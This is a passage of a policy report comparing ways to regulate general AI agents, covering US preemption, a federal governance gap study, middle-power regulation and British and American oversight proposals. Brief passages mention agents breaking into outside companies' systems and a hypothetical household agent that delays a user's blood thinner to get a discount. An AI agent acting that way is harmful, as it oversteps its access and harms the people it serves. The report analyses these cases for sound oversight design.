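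The Trump administration wants a single national policy in place of differing state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House officials to draft legislation preempting those that conflict with federal policy. The order cannot override state laws by itself; that requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. An earlier attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

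Companies have a fair argument that fifty sets of rules would be wasteful, since a model is the same in every state. But if Congress replaced California's reporting duty with only voluntary commitments, it would leave a gap in regulators' authority and probably in their information too.

### Where federal attention goes

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares what federal AI documents discuss with where experts see danger. It covers 684 laws, bills, orders and other documents whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each document by how fully it covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. In a separate survey in late 2025, 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 over three rounds.

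The researchers counted how many documents mentioned a sector and how many of those described specific controls or duties:

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 (per cent) | Share of mentions with detailed coverage (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61 | 68 |
| Public administration | 392 | 57 | 69 |
| Information | 310 | 45 | 45 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25 | 39 |
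| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14 | 39 |

The mismatch is a sector's vulnerability rating for a risk, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, minus the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and manipulation, a rating of 5, which converts to 1. Only 20 per cent of the documents on that risk mention finance, so the mismatch is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

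For each sector, the researchers squared the 24 differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives more weight to large mismatches. Finance had the largest mismatch. When they also accounted for how detailed the documents were, the two largest mismatches were in finance and health care, and a household agent that pays bills and orders medicine works in both.

Federal documents contain even less about agents affecting one another. Only nine mention risks from interactions between AI systems, and only one of those nine covers the risks in detail.

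The study measures attention, not legal protection. It leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, including the many that govern American banks and hospitals. It also counts both laws in force and bills that never passed. The researchers chose the AI model after comparing its classifications with human experts' on just six documents, so small differences between sectors may not mean much. The shortage of documents on interacting agents is better evidence of a gap, because older laws are less likely to deal with that problem.

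### Countries that regulate other countries' models

Most governments have to regulate models that companies elsewhere have built. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models, and called them "AI middle powers". France and Canada were borderline cases, because Mistral and Cohere develop general models there. The researchers included both because published outside estimates put the computing power used to train those models below the study's threshold for the most advanced.

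The researchers read the text of laws, guidance, strategies and proposals, and recorded individual provisions in four areas:

1. Assessing serious risks.
2. Evaluating models and verifying the results.
3. Prohibiting certain systems or uses, and detecting violations.
4. Reporting serious incidents.

They also recorded when a jurisdiction had no provision in an area. The figures describe the position on 30 July 2026.

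Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

Four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Like the British regulators, they mostly supervise the businesses that use a model. Almost all of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could help supply missing information but lacked the power to act on what they found, so another authority would have to deal with any danger.

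The prohibitions dealt with uses of AI nearly four times as often as with the capabilities of AI systems. A country can, for instance, ban using an agent to commit fraud without restricting agents capable of it. This approach leaves legitimate uses alone, but enforcement usually begins after someone has broken the law.

The number of provisions is a limited measure of how well a country oversees AI. One strong duty that a regulator actively enforces may protect people better than ten vague ones, and a law that never mentions AI can still bind a company that uses an agent.

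Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that countries without a leading developer have little hope of controlling how companies build AI models and should govern how people deploy them. Most of the twenty countries already do this. Their regulators can order a local bank to stop using a faulty agent, but outside the EU they cannot legally require the developer to test the model first.

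## Proposals for dividing the oversight of general agents

Proposals for overseeing general agents differ over whether to create a new public body and how much power to give it. The smallest change would leave oversight with sector regulators, who would coordinate better, perhaps with advice from an expert body. A larger one would add a regulator for the most powerful models, and the largest would give a single AI authority binding powers over models and their uses.

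### Sector regulators that coordinate better

Britain already leaves AI to its existing regulators. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of them: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. According to Computer Weekly, regulators told the committee they would rather have a body to coordinate existing regulators than a single super-regulator, and stressed that AI is a general-purpose technology.

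Under one proposal, existing regulators would each oversee agents in their own field. Each would keep its licences, inspections and fines, and a licensed bank would not need a second approval for its agent. The regulators' new work would be to pool complaints and test agents together. There is a good argument for this approach, because an agent usually does harm in the course of a particular activity, and the regulator of that activity knows what should have happened. A banking supervisor, for example, can see that money went to the wrong account without understanding the model. Existing regulators also have an interest in this proposal, since a super-regulator might take over some of their work.

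A regulator that holds a bank responsible for its agent assumes that the bank can understand and control it. The main difficulty is that the bank may not know enough to do so. Reed and colleagues give three reasons: suppliers may withhold what they know about a model's failings, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would still hold the bank mainly responsible, but would also have regulators consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

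This would extend sector regulators' authority beyond the firms they license. British law already allows this in finance. Under a 2023 Act, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and the financial regulators can then make rules for the services it provides to financial firms. Those rules would not cover the same supplier's services to hospitals.

### An expert body that advises

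Ryan Calo, an American law professor, proposed an advisory agency in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings, 2014). He began with Toyota drivers who reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, lacked the expertise to examine the software, so it asked NASA for help. NASA's engineers took ten months and found no electronic cause. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury nevertheless held Toyota liable for a fatal crash, after an expert who had studied Toyota's source code blamed the software.

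Borrowing engineers from the space programme is not a lasting solution, and Calo thought government bodies were making avoidable mistakes without engineers of their own. Nevada's first driverless car law, passed in 2011, defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the state had to replace the definition. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years studying radios that choose their own frequencies. Agencies often did not hear about what others had learned.

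The commission would start with a handful of engineers working alongside specialists in law and policy. It would fund research, advise agencies and legislators, bring companies and campaigners together, and file briefs in court cases about complex software. It would not make rules or impose penalties. Calo thought a general enforcement regime would be a mistake while the technology was so new. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, because agents have since broken into outside companies' systems.

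Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* describes a recommendation to make Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, independent by statute. The centre would have looked for gaps between regulators and advised them on AI. Most contributors to the review behind the recommendation thought a single AI regulator would be impractical because it would overlap with the bodies already responsible for each sector.

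An advisory body can compare cases from every sector without giving anyone a new veto. But it can only request evidence, so a provider could refuse to hand over an agent's logs, and a regulator could ignore its advice.

Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* raised a different doubt, citing bureaucratic precedents that count against Calo's good intentions. Sceptics have some grounds for suspicion, because Calo described the commission as "the kernel of an agency" that might one day regulate. This gradual start could also be an advantage, since staff would gain experience before they had regulatory power.

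### A regulator for the most powerful models

One model can serve banks, hospitals and households at once, so a legislature could make one body responsible for the model and leave its uses to sector regulators. The EU's AI Office already has part of this role. In the United States the most detailed recent outline comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

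1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, and even training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
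3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply only to using a model to develop the next one, so it would not delay a bank that wanted to buy the model.

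Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that voluntary safety measures fail if even one company ignores them. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies similar needs in Britain, where regulation does not provide for, among other things, statutory access to models, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous systems.

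David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. For example, if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

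The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small model to sort its invoices should be exempt. The burden would fall mainly on a new company trying to train its own frontier model. Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

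In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked after an earlier essay by Amodei whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and waits 14 days before a new model may do research on its successors. A law requiring these practices would therefore impose on its rivals some burdens that Anthropic has already accepted. The rules may still be right, but legislators should get independent advice on which models to cover and who may evaluate them. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough.

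A model regulator also creates a new boundary. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss risks that arise once an agent is deployed. If an agent prioritizes a discount over a prescription, for example, the agent's provider may blame the model, while the model's developer may blame the provider's instruction to save money.

Investigators could rerun the task with different instructions, then with a different model. It makes sense to start with the provider if new instructions fix the fault, and with the developer if the fault appears in several firms' agents built on the same model. Some faults will require investigating both. To reduce the risk that complaints are neglected, the law could require the regulator that receives a complaint to keep the case until the other accepts it.

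### A single authority with binding powers

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, made the best-known case for a single authority in his 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms*. His proposed agency could classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, require disclosure and restrict how people use them, and keep some off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. Tutt argued that criminal law and private lawsuits could not cope with complex algorithms, and that prevention needed one national body with expert staff. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa returns to the idea of a dedicated body in *The Artificial Intelligence Commission*, forthcoming in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2027.

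In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called on 14 September for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. The regulator would be the central place to raise concerns about AI. It would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and could punish wrongdoing. The bill would ban some uses and require prior approval for other systems that posed a high risk to human rights. Every firm in the supply chain would have to look for such risks, and its duties would depend on its role and how serious the risk was.

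The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), makes the strongest argument for these powers. It objects that large technology companies can pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent a fault. A single authority could pursue whichever firm was best able to fix the fault.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specialist regulator. The comparison supports the case for expertise, but a general agent, unlike a drug, changes after approval. The California Public Utilities Commission took 198 days to review Waymo's fourth filing. If an agent's review took that long, a provider that issued monthly updates would release six before the decision. Approval would have to cover the provider's methods for testing updates,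 with a fresh review only for major changes.

The authority would also need to know about banking, medicine and every other field in which agents work. It could get that knowledge from sector regulators, but if both the authority and the medical regulator had to approve a medical agent, the second approval would lead to more wrongful refusals as well as more safety. Parliament could avoid some duplication by having one body run a joint assessment, as the EU does for medical devices that use AI.

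Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a much weaker AI Authority. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill introduced in November 2023, passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it has not become law.

Lord Holmes told Tech Monitor that a central body could look across the whole economy, which separate regulators cannot do. His bill would have made the Authority responsible for aligning existing regulators, finding gaps between them and accrediting auditors. Ministers would have written most of the binding duties later, including a requirement that businesses using AI appoint a responsible officer. Despite its name, the Authority would have been closer to Calo's commission than to Tutt's agency. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* combines the two ideas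 in a national AI centre that would have "strong regulatory authority" and also convene the sector regulators.

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due within two months, by 14 November, but it had not published one by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and experts urged the prime minister to legislate. The closest it has come to an answer is a letter that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), sent to the Commons business committee on 23 September. He neither accepted nor rejected a new regulator, writing that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

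### Three failures under each design

Three hypothetical failures can show where the designs differ. In the first, a bank's agent sends $4,000 of a customer's money to the wrong company. In the second, a woman's household agent takes a hospital discount and delays her blood thinner. In the third, an update makes a model misread dates, which affects many sectors.

The times in the table are rough estimates. They assume that each body has enough staff and uses its powers.

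| Design | Wrong payment | Delayed blood thinner | Misread dates | Who could block a useful agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | The bank stops the agent within hours | Probably nobody learns the cause | Each regulator acts on its own firms, over weeks or months | The regulator of each sector, for that sector |
| Expert body | The bank, within hours | The body may find the fault in tests but cannot order a repair | The body finds the cause in weeks; the developer decides what to do | Nobody new |
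| Model regulator | The bank, within hours | It can act only if the model is at fault and the law covers this harm | It can order a repair within days of finding the cause, if the law covers ordinary faults | The model regulator, for every sector at once |
| Single authority | The bank, within hours | It can order the provider to fix the agent within days, once it learns of the fault | It can order a repair within days of finding the cause | The authority, as well as existing sector regulators |

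The wrong payment is the easiest case. The customer sees it on her statement and complains, and the bank can switch off the agent before any regulator investigates. The financial regulator can then make the bank compensate her and explain what went wrong. A new authority would add little beyond requiring a second report, unless the bank traced the mistake to a model that other firms also use.

The problem in the blood thinner case is hard to discover because the woman may never realise that the agent was to blame. Reed and colleagues note that an agent built elsewhere may tolerate risks that its user would not, and that such differences are hard to detect. An expert body could test for them before anyone is harmed. It could give agents a simulated household with too little money and see what they postpone. Publishing the results would put pressure on providers but couldn't force them to change.

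A single authority could require that test and order a provider to switch off payments until its agent passed. The authority's complaints office would help only people who knew that an agent had harmed them. To find other people who were harmed, the provider would have to search its logs for cases of missed medicine, which means reading records that users would rather keep private. The law would need to specify who may search the logs and for what.

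Amodei's outline would probably not cover a late prescription, even if the model were at fault, because its tests concern biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A legislature could give a model regulator wider duties, but the regulator would then need to know much more about ordinary uses.

The misread dates show why it is useful for one body to monitor several sectors. Any of the designs could include pooling complaints, which would make the pattern easier to see. An expert body could then look for the cause, but neither it nor the sector regulators could generally order the developer to repair the model. The developer might well repair it anyway to keep its customers, so the power to order a repair matters most when the repair is expensive or the developer denies the fault.

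A regulator with the power to withdraw a model could do a great deal of damage with one bad order. If a fault spoils one task in 10,000, withdrawing the model stops the other 9,999 as well, including work in hospitals. Ordering the developer to restore the previous version would usually be better, but this is possible only if the developer has kept that version available. Wrongly refusing a model before release would also affect every sector, whereas an agent wrongly refused by one sector regulator may still be used elsewhere.

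### What could begin without new law

Sector regulators could start pooling complaints and testing agents together under existing powers, as long as they respected limits on sharing confidential information. They would generally need legislation to regulate developers they do not license.

An expert body could also start soon. Calo accepted that an existing institution, such as the standards agency NIST, could in theory do the work, though he preferred a new one with its own mandate. Ministers could ask Britain's AI Security Institute to advise sector regulators on agents. The institute has no statutory powers, so it would depend on developers' cooperation until Parliament gave it the power to demand models and logs.

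Britain and the United States would each need a new law to create a regulator that can block a model. Developers can adopt parts of Amodei's outline voluntarily, but a company that agrees to embedded evaluators can later remove them. The EU already has a model regulator, but would have to amend the AI Act to make that regulator the single authority for every use. In any jurisdiction, a single authority with power to approve or stop agents would need more legislation than the other proposals, because lawmakers would also have to decide which powers the existing regulators kept.

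In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now support AI safety legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so creating a new American regulator without the president's agreement would require substantial Republican support.
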